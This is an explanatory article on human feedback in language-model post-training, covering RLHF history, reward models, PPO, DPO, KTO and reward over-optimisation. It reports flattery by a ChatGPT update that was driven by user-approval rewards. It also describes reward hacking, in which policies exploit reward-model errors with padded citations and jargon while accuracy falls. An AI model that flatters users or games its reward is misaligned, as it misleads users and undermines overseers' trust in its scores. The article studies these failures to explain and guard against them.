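# Human feedback in the post-training of deployed AI models

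## In what sense does post-training put a human in the loop?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first broad phase of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions and follows instructions.

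People often describe post-training as having a "human in the loop" because much of it draws on human judgement. They use the same phrase for a doctor who signs off an AI system's recommendation before a patient gets the drug, and who can stop a bad one. Unlike the doctor, the people whose judgements go into post-training mostly cannot stop a bad output, and using the same phrase for both roles causes a good deal of confusion about human feedback.

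### One question, from pre-training to release

Suppose a tenant types: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a scuff on the wall. Can they do that?"

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, will continue this text, but not necessarily with an answer. It might add a second tenant's complaint or a list of similar questions, since all of these follow such a sentence on the web. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says pre-training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more and gives a real example of how the resulting model behaves. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, a base model supplied the name and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model of the same size named the president, gave the dates of the two terms and stopped. OpenAI's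 *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a deeper mismatch between imitating people and answering well. Because these are different goals, a model that predicts what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first step of post-training. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. For the tenant's question, a rater (a person paid to write, compare, score or correct responses under written guidelines) might explain that many places don't let landlords charge for ordinary wear, and ask where the tenant lives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors for work of this kind when it built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The example answers covered about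 13,000 prompts. The training hardly differs from pre-training, because the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of answers that people considered good examples.

Writing such answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. So developers also collect preference signals, which are records that a person liked, disliked or preferred an output. Suppose the model drafts two replies to the tenant. One says flatly that the landlord is breaking the law, and the other explains ordinary wear and adds that the rules depend on the country. A rater picks the second. In the classic method, that choice helps train a separate reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and then scores new answers in their place. Further training makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues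 ran this last stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, after the raters had finished their work for that round.

The human share has since shrunk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then training on reward signals from several sources, including users' approval. Lambert notes that AI feedback, in which a model is the judge, has replaced much of the comparing that people used to do. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip preferences and check the final answer or run the tests. According to Lambert, human preferences are still used, but they evolve more slowly than the rest of the field and get less of its attention. So a model can go through post-training without any person ever judging an answer like the tenant's.

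### Where the method came from

Researchers had been training simple agents on human scores and rankings for years when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method is useful for teaching behavior such as a backflip, because almost anyone can tell which of two attempts came closer, even though hardly anyone can write a formula that rewards a good one. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, because a learned reward function scored the rest.

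In 2020 OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 80 contractors choosing between two summaries at a time. In an earlier project, labellers had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought average, and the trained models reflected those ratings. This time OpenAI paid labellers by the hour, held video calls with them and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarisation to nearly anything a user might ask. Most of their prompts came from people trying earlier versions of the model, but labellers had to write the prompts for the first version. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year, and much of the post-training since then has followed the same recipe.

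### Three roles under one name

Broadly, human-in-the-loop means that human judgement is a working part of how a system is built, trained or operated. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use the phrase for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels, while lawyers in the EU use it for a person with a place in the decision-making chain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces separate lineages in aviation, where the human must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning, where the human supplies data. For language models, it helps to distinguish three people.

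| Role | What the person sees | What the person can change | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller, during a system's construction | One item, often the algorithm's own pick | The label on that item, and through it the model | Moments in interactive systems, otherwise the next training run |
| Rater or user whose judgement trains the next version | A prompt with one or more answers | One record among many in a future training set | Hours at the very fastest, more often weeks or months |
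| Reviewer, during use | One output or proposed action | Whether that output takes effect, and in what form | At once, for that output only |

The role of labeller comes from an older kind of machine learning, in which models mostly classify things, such as email as spam or not spam, or tissue as tumour or healthy. In active learning, which Settles (2009) reviews in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, the algorithm selects the items for a person to label, often the ones it is least certain about, because well-chosen examples improve accuracy more per label. Researchers call this person the "oracle". *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) observes that the system stays in control throughout and the oracle only answers its queries.

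Interactive machine learning shows people more of what their input does. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes Crayons, a 2003 program that learned to separate an object from its background. The user brushed over a few parts of an image, the program redrew its guess for the whole picture, and the user brushed wherever the guess was wrong. People with no training in machine learning could steer the program because they saw what each stroke did.

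*Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) classes training on human feedback as interactive machine learning, in which people supply information frequently and shape learning as it happens. That description fits the 2017 robot experiments quite well, because the comparisons, the reward function and the agent's training all ran side by side. It fits InstructGPT less well, because most of its comparisons were of answers from the fine-tuned model, before the reward-driven stage began. The cycle could repeat with new comparisons on the newest model, but the people rating answers did not see their ratings change the model as they worked.

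*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the "human in the loop" metaphor, still accepts that learning from feedback is a genuine iterative loop, but doubts that anything similar happens when a person and a machine decide a case together. By that standard, post-training fits the phrase better than most office approval procedures do. The loop, however, runs from one version of the model to the next. When a rater marks down a bad answer about deposits, later versions will, if all goes well, give such answers less often, but the rating does not correct the answer a tenant has already received.

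By contrast, run-time oversight, in which a person reviews, approves or stops a system's outputs while it is in use, acts on individual outputs rather than on the model itself. Suppose a housing charity uses the model to draft letters for tenants, which makes the charity a deployer (an organisation that puts someone else's model to use). A caseworker reads every draft before it goes out. This fits the description of human-in-the-loop on the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2026), in which the AI makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens. If a draft states the wrong deadline for a claim, the caseworker fixes it and the tenant never sees the error. The next draft may well have the same error, because fixing a letter doesn't change the model's weights.

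Reviewers differ in how much depends on them. If no letter can go out without the caseworker, Baum and Laux call the caseworker's part constitutive, and they reserve "in the loop" for this case. If letters go out automatically but a supervisor can intercept them, the supervisor's part is corrective, and the supervisor is "on the loop". Either position guarantees little unless the person also has the information, ability and authority to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves decisions and is not just a symbolic gesture.

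People can also review an AI system's answers after users have read them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study in which tutors read logs of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. A tutor who marks old transcripts does almost the same work as a rater who marks sample answers, except that the tutor's judgements go to the people running the service and the rater's go into a training set.

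AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or sending messages, often ask the user for permission before they act. The user's answer determines whether the command runs, and the developer may also keep a record of it and train on it later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the same person can therefore be both an overseer and a source of data for a later model. Only the overseer role protects the user's files, since any training happens after the command has been approved or refused.

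### What happens after a thumbs-down

The tenant who gets a poor answer from ChatGPT and clicks the thumbs-down is giving user feedback, a preference signal from someone using the deployed product. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the click lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. But if the tenant asks again in a new chat, the same model replies.

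A user's click does not change the model immediately, mostly for mechanical reasons. Producing an answer uses the weights without altering them. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers ran the company's Claude 3 models from the same file, and that the "model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Because all users share that file, editing it for one would change it for everyone. One click also carries very little information. It might mean that the answer was false, too long, or true but unwelcome. Developers therefore pool many signals, train a candidate model and test it before release. OpenAI lists its tests as automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a trial on a small share of users. Over roughly the first year of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates,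 each with new post-training.

The cycle can go much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor can turn users' reactions into a new version of its Composer model in about five hours, which allows several versions a day. Each version still goes through collection, training, testing and release, so a developer who rejects a bad edit has to deal with that edit before the feedback can change the model.

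This confuses users because assistants do seem to learn from them. If the tenant writes "I live in Glasgow", the model will take account of it for the rest of the chat, because it processes the whole conversation each time it replies. With memory features, the application also stores notes about the user and supplies them to the model in later chats. The model itself, though, stays the same until somebody retrains it, as the University of Sydney (2025) explains. Anthropic's *Release notes* for July 2026 describe Claude's memory as separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. A "Glasgow" entry changes the answers this tenant gets about deposits but doesn't affect anyone else's.

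A system prompt is a block of text that the developer or deployer places ahead of the conversation. It affects every user at once, again without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps begin every conversation with one, that it provides current information and encourages certain behaviours, and that the company revises it periodically. Those revisions don't apply to customers who use the model through the API, so the same weights can behave differently there than in the apps.

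In April 2025, OpenAI found that a GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and changing the system prompt proved faster than replacing the model. The company changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, which it said quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours even though that version was already trained and tested.

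Under OpenAI's terms for business customers, the company does not train on their inputs or outputs unless they opt in. If the housing charity uses such a service and keeps the default, its caseworker can correct the same wrong deadline every week for a year, and none of those corrections will change the model. But the charity can immediately add the right deadline to the instructions it sends with every request.

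## How does a human judgement become a change in the model?

When a rater prefers one reply about the tenant's deposit to another, the developer receives a record of the question, the two replies and which one won. Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly, so that an algorithm can work out which small adjustment to each weight would reduce it. In pre-training, the loss can be computed directly from the text, because the text contains the right next token. But nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a tenant, so developers use preference data instead, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a proxy signal.

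### From a choice to a score

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often, though not always:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here, z is the gap between two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

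The reward model's prediction of which answer people will prefer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same question. The gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better that answer is. If nearly every rater finds one answer slightly clearer, the gap will be large, but if raters split 73 to 27 over something they care about a great deal, it will be only about 1.

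To get the scores, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. Lambert's online RLHF Book (the letters stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback) gives the standard loss for training this reward model on one comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the tenant's better reply 1 point below the worse one. It then gives the rater's choice a 27% probability, and the loss is 1.31. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 0.31 if the better reply were 1 point ahead. The strength of the correction is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.73 for the wrong ranking and 0.27 for the right one. Choices with a low predicted probability therefore change the model most. This helps correct its mistakes, but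 it also means that a rater who clicks the wrong button can have a large effect.

The same weights score every text, so a correction on this pair also shifts the scores of similar replies to other questions. A limited set of comparisons can therefore produce scores for answers that no person has read. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or an AI made the choice.

### From a score to new probabilities

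The reward model only scores text, so the developer still has to change the policy, which is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. In the classic method, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples replies from the policy and makes those that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The most common algorithm has been PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much the policy can change in one step. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the algorithm makes a reply more likely by making its tokens more likely at their positions in the reply.

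If the developer rewarded nothing but a high score, the policy could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. So the objective includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model that training started from:

average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new policy writes. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two policies separate, and β sets how strongly it is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

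This objective has an exact solution. Under the penalty, each reply is in effect worth r − β log(new/old). If one reply were worth more than another by this measure, moving some probability towards it would improve the total, so at the optimum all replies must be worth the same. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

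The model might give the tenant one of three replies. The flat one says that the landlord is breaking the law, the partial one explains ordinary wear, and the full one does the same and adds that the rules depend on the country.

| Reply | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Partial | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
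| Full | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^2 = 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each result by 2.79 gives the fourth column. Halving β squares each multiplier, so the full reply's multiplier becomes nearly 55.

With β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32. With β = 0.5, it rises to 1.76, with a KL divergence of 0.92. The optimal policy doesn't give the full reply every time because that would raise the KL divergence to 1.61, for a reward of only 2. At β = 1, the reward minus the KL divergence would then be 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the policy before this training and 1.03 for the optimum.

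The formula also shows how much the result depends on the starting model. A reply with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, and one with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 2 would end up, at β = 1, below three in a million. At this value of β, preference training mostly changes the odds among replies the model was already fairly likely to write. A smaller β can make rare replies much more likely, which can improve the model or make it worse.

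A real policy has far too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z. Reinforcement learning instead samples some replies at a time and moves gradually towards the solution, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sampling by reading the solution backwards. If rewards determine the best policy, then the best policy also reveals the rewards:

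r = β log(new/old) + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given question. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The table can be used to check this. With β = 1, the full reply's probability went from 0.20 to 0.53, a log ratio of 0.97, and the flat reply's went from 0.50 to 0.18, a log ratio of −1.03. The difference between the log ratios is 2, which equals the gap between the two replies' rewards.

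Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log(new/old) for the chosen reply − β log(new/old) for the rejected reply )

Every quantity here is a probability that the policy or its frozen starting copy can compute directly. The two copies are identical when training begins, so both log ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Each comparison then pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down, with a stronger push when the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

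DPO removes the separate reward model, the sampling of new replies during training and the reinforcement learning loop. It still needs the human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry assumption and a choice of β. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The RLHF Book lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models that later used DPO or a variant.

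The loss depends only on the margin between the two replies. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, the policy can therefore lower its loss while the chosen reply becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Suppose the probability of the full reply drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of the flat reply from 0.50 to 0.05. With β = 1, the predicted preference for the full reply rises from 50% to 83%, so the loss falls. But 0.55 of the probability has moved to other replies, and this comparison contains no information about whether those are any good.

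### Learning from a single thumb

Comparisons suit paid raters, but a user of a deployed product normally sees only one reply and may click thumbs up or thumbs down, so there is no second reply to compare it with.

One solution is to train the reward model as an ordinary classifier. It predicts the probability of a thumbs-up as p = sigmoid(r), where r is the reward model's score. Its loss is the standard cross-entropy loss, which is −log p after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs-down. The RLHF Book describes this loss for models that learn from answers independently labelled correct or incorrect, and it fits user reactions just as well. Meta has trained a model to predict its users' reactions. The classifier's scores can then train the policy in the same way as scores from comparisons. Some other methods learn from the user's next message instead of a rating.

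Single labels, however, don't control for differences between raters or questions. In a comparison, both replies answer the same question from the same person, so a harsh rater or an upsetting question affects both scores equally and the effect cancels out. With single labels, the classifier has to separate poor answers from unwelcome ones by averaging over many users, and it may not succeed.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains the policy directly on single labels, much as DPO does with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Write h for log(new/old), the same log ratio as in DPO. The loss for one labelled reply is

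- after a thumbs-up, λ_up × (1 − sigmoid(β(h − z)))
- after a thumbs-down, λ_down × (1 − sigmoid(β(z − h)))

The reference point, z, is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from its starting copy. If training makes a good reply more likely in a way that also makes many other replies more likely, z rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the policy has to learn what is specific to the good reply. Computing z exactly would require fresh samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by pairing prompts in a batch with replies to other prompts and averaging the log ratios.

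The two λ weights compensate for an imbalance between good and bad labels. If there are ten bad labels for every good one, the recommended setting is λ_down = 1 and λ_up between 10 and 15, so that the bad examples don't outweigh the good ones.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used only "good" or "bad" labels while DPO used pairs. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed. In another test, keeping only one reply per prompt cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat a reference answer 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, although the margins of error overlap. These labels came from research datasets, mostly by splitting each comparison into a good and a bad example, and clicks from real users may be messier. Later work has used KTO beyond chat. For instance, *MR-Align*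 (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

DPO and KTO also treat doubtful labels differently. DPO pushes hardest on pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, even if the label is wrong. In KTO, the push fades to almost nothing when h is very far from z in either direction, so the method tends to ignore labels that the policy is very far from fitting. This protects it from misclicks, but it may also ignore examples that are correct but difficult.

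A related problem arises when raters disagree. Suppose 60% prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO's optimal policy can still favour B if B was much more likely than A to begin with. With β = 0.1, B would have to start out more than about 58 times as likely as A. KTO's update, with equal λ weights, moves the odds towards the majority's choice in this situation.

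### Several rewards at once

Developers rarely train on a single reward. They might have one model for helpfulness, another for safety and a third for user approval, plus automatic checks for code and mathematics. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

According to the RLHF Book, the final stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 combined rewards for checkable answers to reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Other recipes add rewards for following a required format or sticking to one language, or penalize length.

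Small changes to the reward weights can have large effects, because a reply's probability depends exponentially on its total reward. Suppose the tenant's model is choosing between an accurate reply and a flattering one, which start out equally likely. An accuracy reward gives them 2 and 0, and an approval reward gives them 0 and 3. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.5, the accurate reply scores 2 and the flattering one 1.5. At β = 0.5, the accurate reply's probability becomes 73%. If the weight on approval rises to 1 while the raters' judgements stay the same, the flattering reply scores 3 and the accurate reply's probability falls to 12%.

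A large weight doesn't guarantee influence either. If a safety model gives nearly the same score to every reply the policy writes, its weight makes almost no difference, because training depends only on the differences between scores. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert offers the intuition that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to move. He applies this to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the others. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the solution as halving β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, so a developer who adds a new reward without rescaling may accidentally loosen the penalty.

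### Fresh answers and stale ones

Once reinforcement learning starts, the model writes answers unlike those the raters compared, and the comparisons gradually go out of date. On-policy data avoids this because it is feedback on responses written by the current version of the model.

The classic method is only partly on-policy, because it trains on fresh replies but scores them using human judgements collected earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the policy samples replies from its current distribution at each step. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), asking people to rate replies in real time would cost too much because training goes through enormous numbers of them. DPO in its basic form uses no fresh replies at all. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) call such methods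 offline, since they learn only from the responses already in the dataset.

Suppose all the comparisons about deposits involve short, plain replies, and the policy then begins to write long ones full of case citations. DPO's loss contains no term for the long replies. A reward model will score them, but it has to extrapolate from the short ones and may do so badly. Only new human comparisons can show whether people find the citations useful or notice that some are invented.

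So developers often work in rounds, with new comparisons each time. DPO fits this schedule as well as PPO does, and it becomes much closer to on-policy if each round uses new replies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows the growth of its errors under optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

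### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Even a good reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. Training favours replies that score highly, including some that do so because of the reward model's mistakes rather than their quality. Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality falls.

The exponential formula is enough to produce this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets up three replies, two common ones that each start at 49% and a rare one that starts at 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. To fill in the example, let the spurious feature be impressive-looking citations, worth 1 in the rare reply and 0 in the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On ordinary output this reward model looks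 fine, because it ranks the two common replies correctly. But as β shrinks and the optimisation gets stronger, the averages change like this:

| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rare, bad reply | 2% | 9% | 23% | 86% |
| Average learned reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

At first the policy gains by replacing the mediocre common reply with the good one. Later that change offers little further gain, and the rare reply comes to dominate. A developer who saw only the middle row would think training was going well throughout.

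Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In over-optimisation, as Lambert points out, the policy does get better at earning the learned reward, including on new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every point along the curve, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and these labels were used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As a policy was optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

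They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how much the first steps help, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

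Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty didn't raise the score at any given distance. They warned that this result could depend on their settings. Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. The two views are compatible, since stopping early is useful if it happens before the gold score peaks.

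Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how much more human feedback would help, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow in line with log M, because a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimising.

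Returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. They trained proxies on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99% of the variation in peak reward, against 57% for a straight line in M, though plain log M fitted almost equally well. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. But they also used a model in place of people, and their theory assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it leaves open whether comparisons on the policy's newest replies would help more.

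Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that it fitted well. Correcting for a bias towards long answers, the obvious possible cause, didn't remove the decline from overoptimization and may have made it worse.

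However, a flawed reward doesn't always make replies worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount, which is harmless because it still ranks the replies correctly. Random errors unrelated to quality usually do little harm too. Gao and colleagues showed that if such errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true reward, so quality still improves. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated in the replies that optimisation favours, like the citations in the example.

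The KL penalty works worst when the reward model's errors are rare but enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if a reward model occasionally overrates a reply by a huge amount, a policy can get an extremely high reward while the true quality of its replies is no better than at the start. The penalty stays small because the policy needs to give the overrated replies only a little extra probability.

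A small KL divergence also does not prove that a policy is safe. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions had a KL divergence of less than 0.01 after 45 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

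Better scores on held-out comparisons aren't a reliable protection either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that generate reasoning before each judgement. They beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

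In the same lecture, Lambert describes a less resource-intensive check that Anthropic tried. The company split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the preference model it was optimised against. But if raters in both halves like confident or flattering answers, both preference models will reward those answers and the scores will stay close.

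## What does human feedback change in a model's behaviour?

A reward score can rise while the answers get worse, so evidence that preference training works has to come from the trained model's behaviour. The usual test is to show people answers from two models and count how often they prefer each. The result depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. A comparison with a base model measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and some of the best-known figures in the field come from such comparisons.

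### Summaries, instructions and conversations

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared training on human preferences with training by imitation alone, using OpenAI models that summarised Reddit posts. The researchers collected 64,832 human judgements between pairs of summaries, and measured each model by how often raters preferred its summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the judgements won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, won 43% of the time. The preference-trained models also summarised news articles well, although their fine-tuning had included only Reddit posts.

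The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters the extra length explained about a third of their lead over models trained by imitation. With length held constant, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time. But the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written examples. The study therefore doesn't show whether comparing summaries is a better use of raters' time than writing good ones.

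Stiennon and colleagues also observed over-optimisation when people judged the outputs. When they optimised policies too strongly against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. These figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had received only supervised fine-tuning. This is the best estimate of what the preference rankings added. Raters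 who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly, so the model had not just learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

Besides pleasing raters more, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT scored lower on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding a term to the training objective that kept the model assigning high probability to ordinary pre-training text.

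*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of preference training on standard test scores depended on model size. Small models did worse after the training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions posed without worked examples, and as well as before on questions posed with them.

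Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on open-ended conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn. The first 86,000 comparisons involved a single model. Later, for about five weeks, the team retrained the assistant roughly weekly and had crowdworkers talk to the new versions, which added 22,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with this fresh data, and a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data also suggested that updating helped. They preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this may not carry over to real-world tasks. The labels behind these results were noisy, since crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on which reply was better only about 63% of the time.

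### One stage at a time

To find out what preference training adds to a modern model, one needs the same model before and after it. *Tülu 3* (2024) published an open recipe with three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The Allen Institute for AI followed the same order for its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report scores after each stage. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning first:

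| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
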